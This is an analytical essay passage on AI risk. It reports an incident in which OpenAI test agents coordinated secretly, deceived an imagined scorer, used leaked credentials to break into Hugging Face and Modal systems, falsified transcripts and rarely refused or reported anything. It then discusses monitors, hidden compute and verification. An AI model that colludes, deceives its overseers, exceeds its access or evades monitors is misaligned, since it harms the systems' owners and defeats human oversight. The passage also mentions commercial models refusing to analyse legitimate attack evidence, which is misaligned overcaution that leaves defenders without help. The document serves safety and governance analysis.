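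The agents soon learned how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They could have got a perfect score by submitting these answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not worked out. So they began a large joint effort to deceive the imagined scorer.

On 10 July, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during this period took part.

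The agents took control of several outside computers. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its production system and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to reach the internet and launch parts of the attack. They stored files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. The only customer content they opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seem connected to the tests, according to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

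OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, which means many had both motives. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

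The agents were trying to pass a test. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents used the outside computers to relay traffic, store files and run commands, but the models ran on OpenAI's chips. A system seeking lasting independence would have needed to copy its weights out of OpenAI's systems and find chips that OpenAI could not switch off.

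### How people found and stopped the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were working together. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the same package store, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of ExploitGym, where agents were using the store to exchange messages. The staff on call decided the run did not have to stop.

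On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator access, so OpenAI took the store offline and replaced it. But the managers responsible for security did not realise how important the messages were, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. New agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Most of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July, including those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, since so many stopped at once. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

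Hugging Face had found the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" but did not connect that system to OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into its own infrastructure. The next day its staff found stolen Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the stolen logins after the attack, so the two companies had been investigating parts of the same incident.

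OpenAI then ended the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model and closely related models. Six days later, it found and shut down one more version.

### What the agents did for one another

The agents cooperated much more closely than their own tasks required. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Agents also agreed on ways to claim ownership of a job, ask others to wait and veto a plan. After some impersonated others, 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message.

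Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent appears to have run the experiment. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, since they were almost out of computing budget or thought the scorer would reject them anyway.

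Cooperation sometimes failed. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

Few agents refused to take part, although many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. When the investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a person, they found only three to six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, while others saw no easy way to do it.

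OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to use improvised channels when the tool was off. Training then rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

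The attack is strong evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves without a human telling them to. It is weaker evidence that different models can, because GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same company as the other attackers and made up only about 5 percent of them. The agents also had little reason to compete. One agent's passing score did not leave another worse off, whereas a chip fully used by one system is unavailable to the rest.

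Still, different models can help one another without agreeing to cooperate. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

### AI systems as defenders

People already need AI to investigate attacks on this scale. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face's AI tools reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions within hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards mistook the evidence for a harmful request. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own servers.

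Wijk and colleagues also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than they could check. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had lied to protect other agents.

The attackers had also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The entries they noticed were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people. A system trying to hide from human investigators might falsify its transcripts more carefully.

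OpenAI tested whether a second AI system would have caught the attack. It gave records of agents involved in the incident to the automatic reviewer it offers customers, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its Codex product. Agents then tried to break into forbidden systems less than 1 percent as often as with the simpler research set-up.

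These results suggest that ordinary safeguards could have prevented much of the damage. But the attackers in the records were not trying to fool that reviewer, and better instructions may do little to restrain a system that only pretends to follow them.

A defender can reduce the risk by using monitors that are unlikely to share flaws. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of attacks will get past both, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10 percent. Monitors from different companies would help only if their models did not share flaws.

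### What would decide the outcome

Having many misaligned systems is most likely to help humans if the systems want incompatible things, reveal themselves at different times and face some defenders that are not misaligned. The first two conditions are doubtful if most of the systems are copies of one model, and the third is also doubtful if the defenders are copies of that model.

Whether misaligned systems work together also depends on how they can communicate. The agents in July could cooperate because they all had access to one package store, and OpenAI could later read their messages because it owned the store. Systems belonging to different companies would have to find one another on the internet, which would be harder, but no single company would have a full record of what they did. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that when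 agents from different organisations interact, they can fail in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach.

Early failures help only if people act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

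Christiano argues that later warnings might not come, because developers will be tempted to train their models not to repeat a failure. The models might learn to behave well, or they might learn that small rebellions get punished and that it is better to wait until they can win.

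## Could companies or governments hide AI projects?

People can act on a warning only if they hear about it. Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and it published an account of the break-in. If the same agents had been working in a secret data centre with no outside connection, only their owner could have noticed anything wrong.

Companies and governments can easily hide an AI project that uses a few dozen chips. By the best public estimate, hiding a project becomes difficult at about 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times as many as one copy of a 1-terabyte model needs. An owner who tries hard might hide an even larger one.

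### Why an owner would hide a project

Much of this secrecy has ordinary business reasons. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. Companies guard these models closely because rivals would like to steal them, but this also keeps outside auditors and policymakers from seeing what dangers they pose. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model of this kind. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) before their staff start using it.

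Barnett notes that governments may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to include them in any tracking scheme. An inspector counting the chips might learn other secrets, so a government could refuse entry even if it had no forbidden project.

Officials may also suspect that a rival is cheating. In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of a US commission on China, said he assumed that Chinese AI developers' "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). An official who believes this has a reason to want a secret project too, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

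Other owners would hide a project because they thought it was safe. A company that had tested its model and found nothing wrong might see an inspection as a pointless delay. Barnett expects people to disagree about how risky a given model is. He thinks models that automate AI research will be especially tempting, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can do immediate harm.

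### How secrecy protects a misaligned system

Suppose a government has a secret site with 20,000 chips, and the model running there seeks more power than its owners intend to give it. The owners don't know this because the model behaves well whenever they test it. They guard the building, supply its electricity and mislead inspectors to keep a lead over a rival. The model gets the kind of protected site that Karnofsky imagined human allies providing, without having to recruit anyone.

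Secrecy also keeps away people who might notice the flaw, such as the outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack. If a secret project's staff became suspicious, they could not ask outside experts for help without revealing the project. And if foreign governments agreed to shut down every copy of a dangerous model, they would miss any copies running on chips they did not know about.

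The owner of a secret site may disconnect it from the internet for fear of spies, which would also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself elsewhere or hire helpers. But the owner built the site to use the model's work, so if the model writes software for an army, for example, staff will carry that software out and install it on other computers.

### Barnett's plan and how governments could lose it

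Barnett asks what would make governments unable to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. Under his plan, governments would ban large training runs and move the bigger clusters into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory so that only these data centres receive them, and check that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training. They would also restrict research that would undermine these limits, such as work on training a model across scattered sites. Each state would enforce the rules at home and let other states verify that it does.

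The plan lets people keep running existing models because it assumes that none is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett uses that term broadly to include a model that could help build a dangerous successor. If many capable misaligned systems were already active, the assumption would be false, and governments would have the harder task of monitoring small clusters from the start.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

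| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips, or cannot track new ones | None |
| Limits on training | None | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training compute |
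| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; threats of enforcement are not credible | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | None |

The five almost irreversible changes all involve knowledge or software. Researchers cannot forget a better method, and a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save many versions during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

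He thinks governments could more easily undo the placement of chips in hidden sites, given enough political support. A hidden data centre therefore does its most lasting damage if it produces a dangerous model before anyone finds it, so searchers need to find it quickly.

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. This uncertainty could justify acting early at almost any level of AI capability, so it does little to help governments decide when to act. But some of his first steps, such as counting chips and making developers report their stockpiles, would impose little burden even if the danger were far off.

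### What sales records, images and electricity use reveal

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. To enforce such an agreement, governments would have to stop misuse of monitored chips, keep new chips out of unmonitored sites, and find chips that owners had already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous work requires fewer chips, finding hidden ones will become impractical before the other two tasks do.

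Investigators looking for hidden AI projects could start with chip sales records. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But this limit holds only if known owners report honestly. A company that owned a million chips could keep 20,000 of them at an undeclared site without changing its purchase records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments also use customs data to track other important components of large computing sites.

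Satellite images can help locate AI chips. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how this sign weakens as a site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
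| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

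The 10,000-chip figure comes from one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts, and missed all four that used less. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't show how small a site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images, which show heat, are particularly promising for finding concealed data centres.

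Analysts usually study data centers by combining images with paperwork. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. A government building a secret site could avoid publishing permits.

Electricity records can expose a data centre because it uses roughly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Investigators who found a steady 10-megawatt load would have to rule these out, along with several hundred known data centres. A 100-chip site would be harder to find because it uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Investigators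 also need either the electricity company's cooperation or a spy who can get its records.

An owner might avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, and note that some aircraft carriers' reactors can generate that much. So a state with naval reactors might be able to power a large site secretly, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

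A company or government could hide an AI data center in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Sensors would be unlikely to detect its heat except in very shallow or calm water. Investigators would have a better chance of finding it during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and tracking the ships that lay power cables. Once the site was built, visits by maintenance crews might be the clearest sign of it. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its owner could disguise the digging as mining.

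Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately concealed them. With concealment, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might stay hidden, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. At sixteen chips per copy, sites of those sizes could run 625 to 6,250 copies of a 1-terabyte model. One proposal they reviewed would monitor any cluster of more than sixteen H100s. If a treaty set that limit, governments could not detect most violations from the air.

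### What network traffic and people reveal

Monitoring internet traffic is most useful for finding one project spread over many sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, considers an owner who puts thousands of chips into many small clusters, each too small to require reporting. MIRI proposes limiting the connections of unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home connection but slower than the links AI hardware normally uses. Investigators could then look for small sites exchanging unusual amounts of data. This would reveal little about a single site that did all its work internally, or about copies of a finished model that exchanged only text.

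Inspectors can examine hardware, but they have to know which building to enter. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. The host has no right to refuse, yet no member has ever used the procedure. An international judge could approve searches, and inspectors could interview researchers and look for notes and records of experiments. An owner could move sixteen chips in a van before inspectors arrived, but would find it hard to empty a data centre of 10,000.

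Employees can report a site that nobody can see from outside. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

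A project with fewer employees is likely to stay secret much longer. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the site in any year, there would be an 87 percent chance that someone reported it within a year. With ten employees, the chance would be 10 percent in the first year and about 40 percent after five. The 1 percent is an assumption, and a government could make it much lower by screening its staff and threatening them with prison. AI systems reduce the number of employees a project needs. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement starts, and they would be much harder to detect than human researchers.

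Intelligence agencies can combine all these clues with intercepted messages, bank records and spies. Scher thinks AI research is harder for them to find than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave a noticeable physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. But he estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems. An agency could notice if several well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also fill the world with false information, making human sources more important.

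Companies would find it harder than governments to hide a large project because they depend on banks, electricity suppliers and local officials, and cannot close the airspace over a building or imprison an employee who talks. Many companies would also obey a ban. Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Officials running a secret government project would not have to fear arrest by their own police.

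### Checking where chips are

Governments could also make chips report their location. In the most developed method, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip of four thousandths of a second means the chip is within 600 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A chip in Beijing therefore could not pass for one in Singapore if a server in Singapore required a fast enough reply.

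*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method already works in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. A state could try to defeat it by extracting a chip's secret key and putting it in another device near the server. The demonstrations are little evidence of how well the chip would protect its key from a state laboratory that had months to take it apart.

The simplest way to evade location checks is to disconnect the chip. Investigators could tell from the missing replies that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. Barnett therefore wants new chips to work only if they keep confirming their location. The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would only make companies verify that advanced chips remain in authorised places. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues that it forbids kill switches,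 but the clause quoted there states only that the law does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's function. Either way, a chip that stopped replying could keep running a model.

A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, the Senate seemed likely to add it to the annual defence bill, although much was still unsettled, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

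The bill's purpose is to keep chips from foreign adversaries. A US company with an undisclosed project in Texas would pass a check that its chips were in the United States. To expose the project, the government would also need a list of the data centres where each company had declared its chips, and location checks precise enough to tell one site from another.

### Checking what chips do

Even if governments know where every chip is, they still have to learn what each one is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks for large-scale AI work. Some use security features inside the chips, some use separate equipment around them, and the rest rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A chip owner who defeated one layer would still have to get past the others.

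A chip could keep a signed record of the programs it runs, or require a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Outside the chip, inspectors could measure its power use and record the data that enters and leaves each group of machines. They could then rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs on a separate computer to check whether the declared program produces the same results.

Rerunning a small sample of jobs can be enough to catch forbidden ones. If inspectors chose one job in every 1,000 at random and an owner ran 10,000 forbidden jobs, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 1 in 20,000. However, the owner must give inspectors some access to its programs and data, which a company or an army may see as a bigger threat than the AI system. The check also depends on the inspectors recording everything, so it would miss a hidden cable or a second set of chips in the next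 room.

In 2026, Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that it would have to withstand attacks by states. Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as an open question whether outside equipment could cover all older chips that lack built-in security. If all monitoring failed, a state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. That would be reliable, but the state would lose the use of those chips.

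These checks are also less useful against a misaligned system than against a cheating owner. They can show that a chip is running the declared model and has not been training a new one, but the chip may pass every check even if the declared model is misaligned.

### Checks between rival states

An agreement between rivals has to satisfy each side that the other is not cheating. Barnett points out that even a state that honestly counted all its chips would have to convince its rivals that it had no others. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today, but might if they came to fear a race to catastrophe. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START also let each side monitor the other with its own satellites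 and sensors, and banned interference with that monitoring.

A state that refuses inspections can still learn and reveal a lot through these less intrusive methods. Refusing is also a warning sign, though a weak one if many states refuse in order to protect unrelated military secrets.

New chips are easier to verify than old ones because few factories make them. Inspectors could count chips as they left these factories and follow them to monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today, and that governments could halt production in the worst case. But they assume each state carries out the controls properly, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other. Controls on new chips also would not cover chips that a state hid before the agreement began.

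Powerful governments are the hardest to stop from hiding AI projects. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay building superhuman AI. In a discussion of the scenario, one participant argued that these two governments could probably build secret projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. If both knew how to build superhuman AI with few chips, each could run it without the other finding out. An agreement would then last only if both governments feared the AI enough not to run it.

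### Two hidden weapons programmes

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. It then built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and had a believable cover as a maker of medicines and vaccines. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. But they grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

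Iran had less success hiding Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant it built inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009, after their intelligence agencies had watched the site for some time. Iran had admitted the plant's existence to international inspectors only days earlier. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had not yet started operating.

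A data centre with 100,000 chips would resemble Fordow in that it needs a large construction project and equipment from few suppliers, which gives foreign agencies a chance to find it before it opens. A site with 1,000 chips is more like one of Biopreparat's laboratories, because it looks like many legitimate buildings and may stay secret until somebody talks. The Soviet case also shows that a state can keep tens of thousands of employees quiet for years, so the earlier estimate of how soon one of 200 people would report a site may be far too optimistic for a police state.

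Chips are easier to control than bacteria in one respect, since a laboratory can grow bacteria but cannot make H100s. But AI is harder to control than uranium enrichment. A hidden centrifuge plant is itself a violation, while a room full of AI chips may have a legitimate use, such as running a shop's recommendation software. Inspectors can find uranium particles on walls and clothing years after enrichment, but a deleted model leaves no comparable trace. A state could also copy an existing dangerous model to its secret site instead of developing one there.

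Foreign inspectors who removed every chip from a secret data centre might not end the AI project there. The owner might still have a copy of the model, which could run on any sixteen chips the inspectors had missed elsewhere. Removing every centrifuge from Iran's Fordow plant, by contrast, would have stopped it from enriching uranium.

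## How many AI projects would have to be watched?

Inspectors and intelligence agencies have limited staff, so their chance of catching a dangerous AI project depends partly on how many projects they have to watch. The number could range from about a dozen to more than 10,000, depending on whether "project" means a company that develops the strongest models, a site with enough chips to train one, a group of chips that can run one, or an organisation that uses AI agents.

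### Developers of the strongest models

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, "a handful" of companies and research labs develop the world's most powerful AI systems. Epoch AI also lists models whose training probably took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In mid-2025 this list had 33 models from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

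Few developers publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI estimated many of the figures from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might exceed the threshold, though Epoch AI thinks they probably don't. The list leaves out unannounced models and is more than a year old.

The count also depends on how each definition treats modified models. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions once. California's law on frontier AI uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and includes the compute a developer spends modifying an existing model, according to the California Department of Technology. A company that downloads a large open-weight model and trains it further could therefore count as a new project under one definition but not under another.

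### Sites that could train or run a model

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres. The largest, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Most of the others are also far bigger than a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 11 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally lists only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, although the minimum is lower outside the United States.

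Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If the rest were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 215 sites in total, with a range of 125 to 330. The real number is probably higher, because Epoch AI is more likely to miss small sites. It also has trouble finding sites in China. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

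Epoch AI has a separate database of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the database covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. If the missing clusters are about the same size as the listed ones, there are between 2,500 and 5,000 clusters in total.

A data centre may also host several projects. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. A large developer may use many sites, and its contracts with the sites' owners are often secret.

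Far more places could run a finished model, since one copy needs only about sixteen H100s. The chips now running worldwide could form up to a million groups of that size, but most are in large data centres, where one operator can watch thousands of groups at once. The number of separate sites with sixteen suitable chips must be much smaller than a million, but it is hard to estimate because researchers tend to miss small sites.

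### Organisations that use agents

ROME diverted chips that its developers had given it, so an organisation doesn't need its own cluster to have a misbehaving agent. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88 percent of organisations use AI. That figure covers all uses of AI, including those that give a system no power to act, and it does not show how many agents are running.

The United States alone has about 6 million companies with employees. If one in a hundred had an agent with permission to order cloud computing, that would be about 60,000 companies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies had mature governance of autonomous agents. At that rate, about 48,000 would lack it. No government could inspect so many companies one by one, so it would have to rely on the companies themselves or on their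 cloud providers.

### The chance that at least one project fails

Suppose each project has a 1 percent chance per year of an undetected loss of control, in which its AI system starts using compute for its own purposes. Nobody has measured the real rate. If the projects' chances are independent, the chance that *n* projects all get through the year without such a loss is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

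| Projects | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Yearly risk per project that would keep this chance at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 0.43% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.26% |
| 99 | 63% | 0.052% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.005% |

Risk also builds up over time. Twenty projects that ran for five years would have a 63 percent chance of at least one loss.

With 200 projects, keeping the yearly chance of any loss of control at 5 percent would require each project to lose control only about once in 3,900 years. It would be very hard to show that a project was that safe. Even if all 200 ran for ten years without a loss, people could be 95 percent confident only that the yearly risk per project was below about 0.15 percent, almost six times the required level. That calculation also assumes people would detect every loss of control, but the main concern here is losses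 they miss.

### Shared flaws, shared monitors and unequal projects

Real projects would not be independent, because many use the same models. Suppose the 200 projects use ten models, with twenty projects per model, and each model has a 1 percent chance per year of a flaw that makes all its projects lose control. The chance that at least one project loses control in a given year falls from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but any loss of control involves at least twenty projects. On average, two projects a year still lose control.

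Whether that is better depends on how many losses people could survive. If a single loss would be catastrophic, 10 percent is much better than 87 percent. But if people could contain one or two escaped systems and not twenty, they would be safer with independent flaws. They would also learn from a few small losses what to fix before a large one happened.

Projects can also share monitoring software. Suppose about 200 projects use the same software, and each has a 10 percent chance per year that its system tries to take control. If there is a 10 percent chance that the software has a blind spot that lets every attempt through, there is a 10 percent chance of about twenty undetected losses of control in one year. Otherwise, the software catches every attempt.

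There may not be enough human inspectors, so adding projects could also make the existing ones more dangerous. A hundred inspectors could assign five people to each of 20 projects, but only one to every two projects if there were 200. If the thinner coverage raised the risk per project from 1 percent to 3 percent, the chance of at least one loss would rise to 99.8 percent.

Some projects are also much riskier than others. Suppose ten of the 200 have a 10 percent yearly risk and the other 190 have a 0.5 percent risk. The average is still about 1 percent, and the chance of at least one loss is still 87 percent. But those ten projects account for about half of the expected losses, so inspectors should start with them. Making all ten perfectly safe would still leave a 61 percent chance of at least one loss among the other 190.

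It isn't obvious which projects are riskiest. The leading developers have the most capable systems and the most chips, so a loss of control there could do the most damage, but they also have large security teams. A small company with a downloaded model may have nobody checking its logs, but its system starts with far fewer chips.

### How fast the number could grow

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. They project how much compute the world will use for training and divide it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's list has almost three models per developer. If that ratio held, 165 models would come from about 60 developers.

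Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 models above the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80, depending mostly on how much companies invest and how many of them train very large models. Both forecasts cover only publicly known models.

The number hardly grows if the threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. This is the better count if only the newest models are dangerous. If a fixed level of ability is enough to make a model dangerous, the number of dangerous models will keep growing as more developers reach that level. It will grow faster than the number of models above 10²⁵ operations, because better methods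 let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 after three years and 16 after almost six, if the training run lasted equally long. At the fastest, it would take about 167 chips after one year and 16 after about 19 months.

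This range is too wide to plan around. At the low end, governments might have several years to set up an inspection system, while at the high end the system could be out of date before inspectors visited the first sites. Past progress may also be a poor guide to small training runs, since some methods that save compute on a large cluster might save much less on a small one.

Hardware is improving as well. In one of the forecasts that Kumar and Manning use, chip efficiency rises by a factor of 1.65 a year, or about 4.5 in three years. About 82 of the newest chips could then do the work of the 370. Ten thousand H100s cost $340 million at their release price. If each newer chip cost the same as an H100, 82 of them would cost $2.8 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

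Open-weight models let people run capable AI without training it themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. When a developer publishes a dangerous model, everyone with enough chips to run it has to be watched too. Kumar and Manning also note that rules on large models may apply to companies that modify them. Their forecast doesn't count those companies.

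Spreading one project's training over several sites would give inspectors more places to watch. If a developer divided 10,000 chips among 100 sites, inspectors would have to find 100 places instead of one, and each might look like a small, harmless project. Barnett points out that both leading AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on how to train efficiently across multiple sites.

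### RAND's model of falling costs

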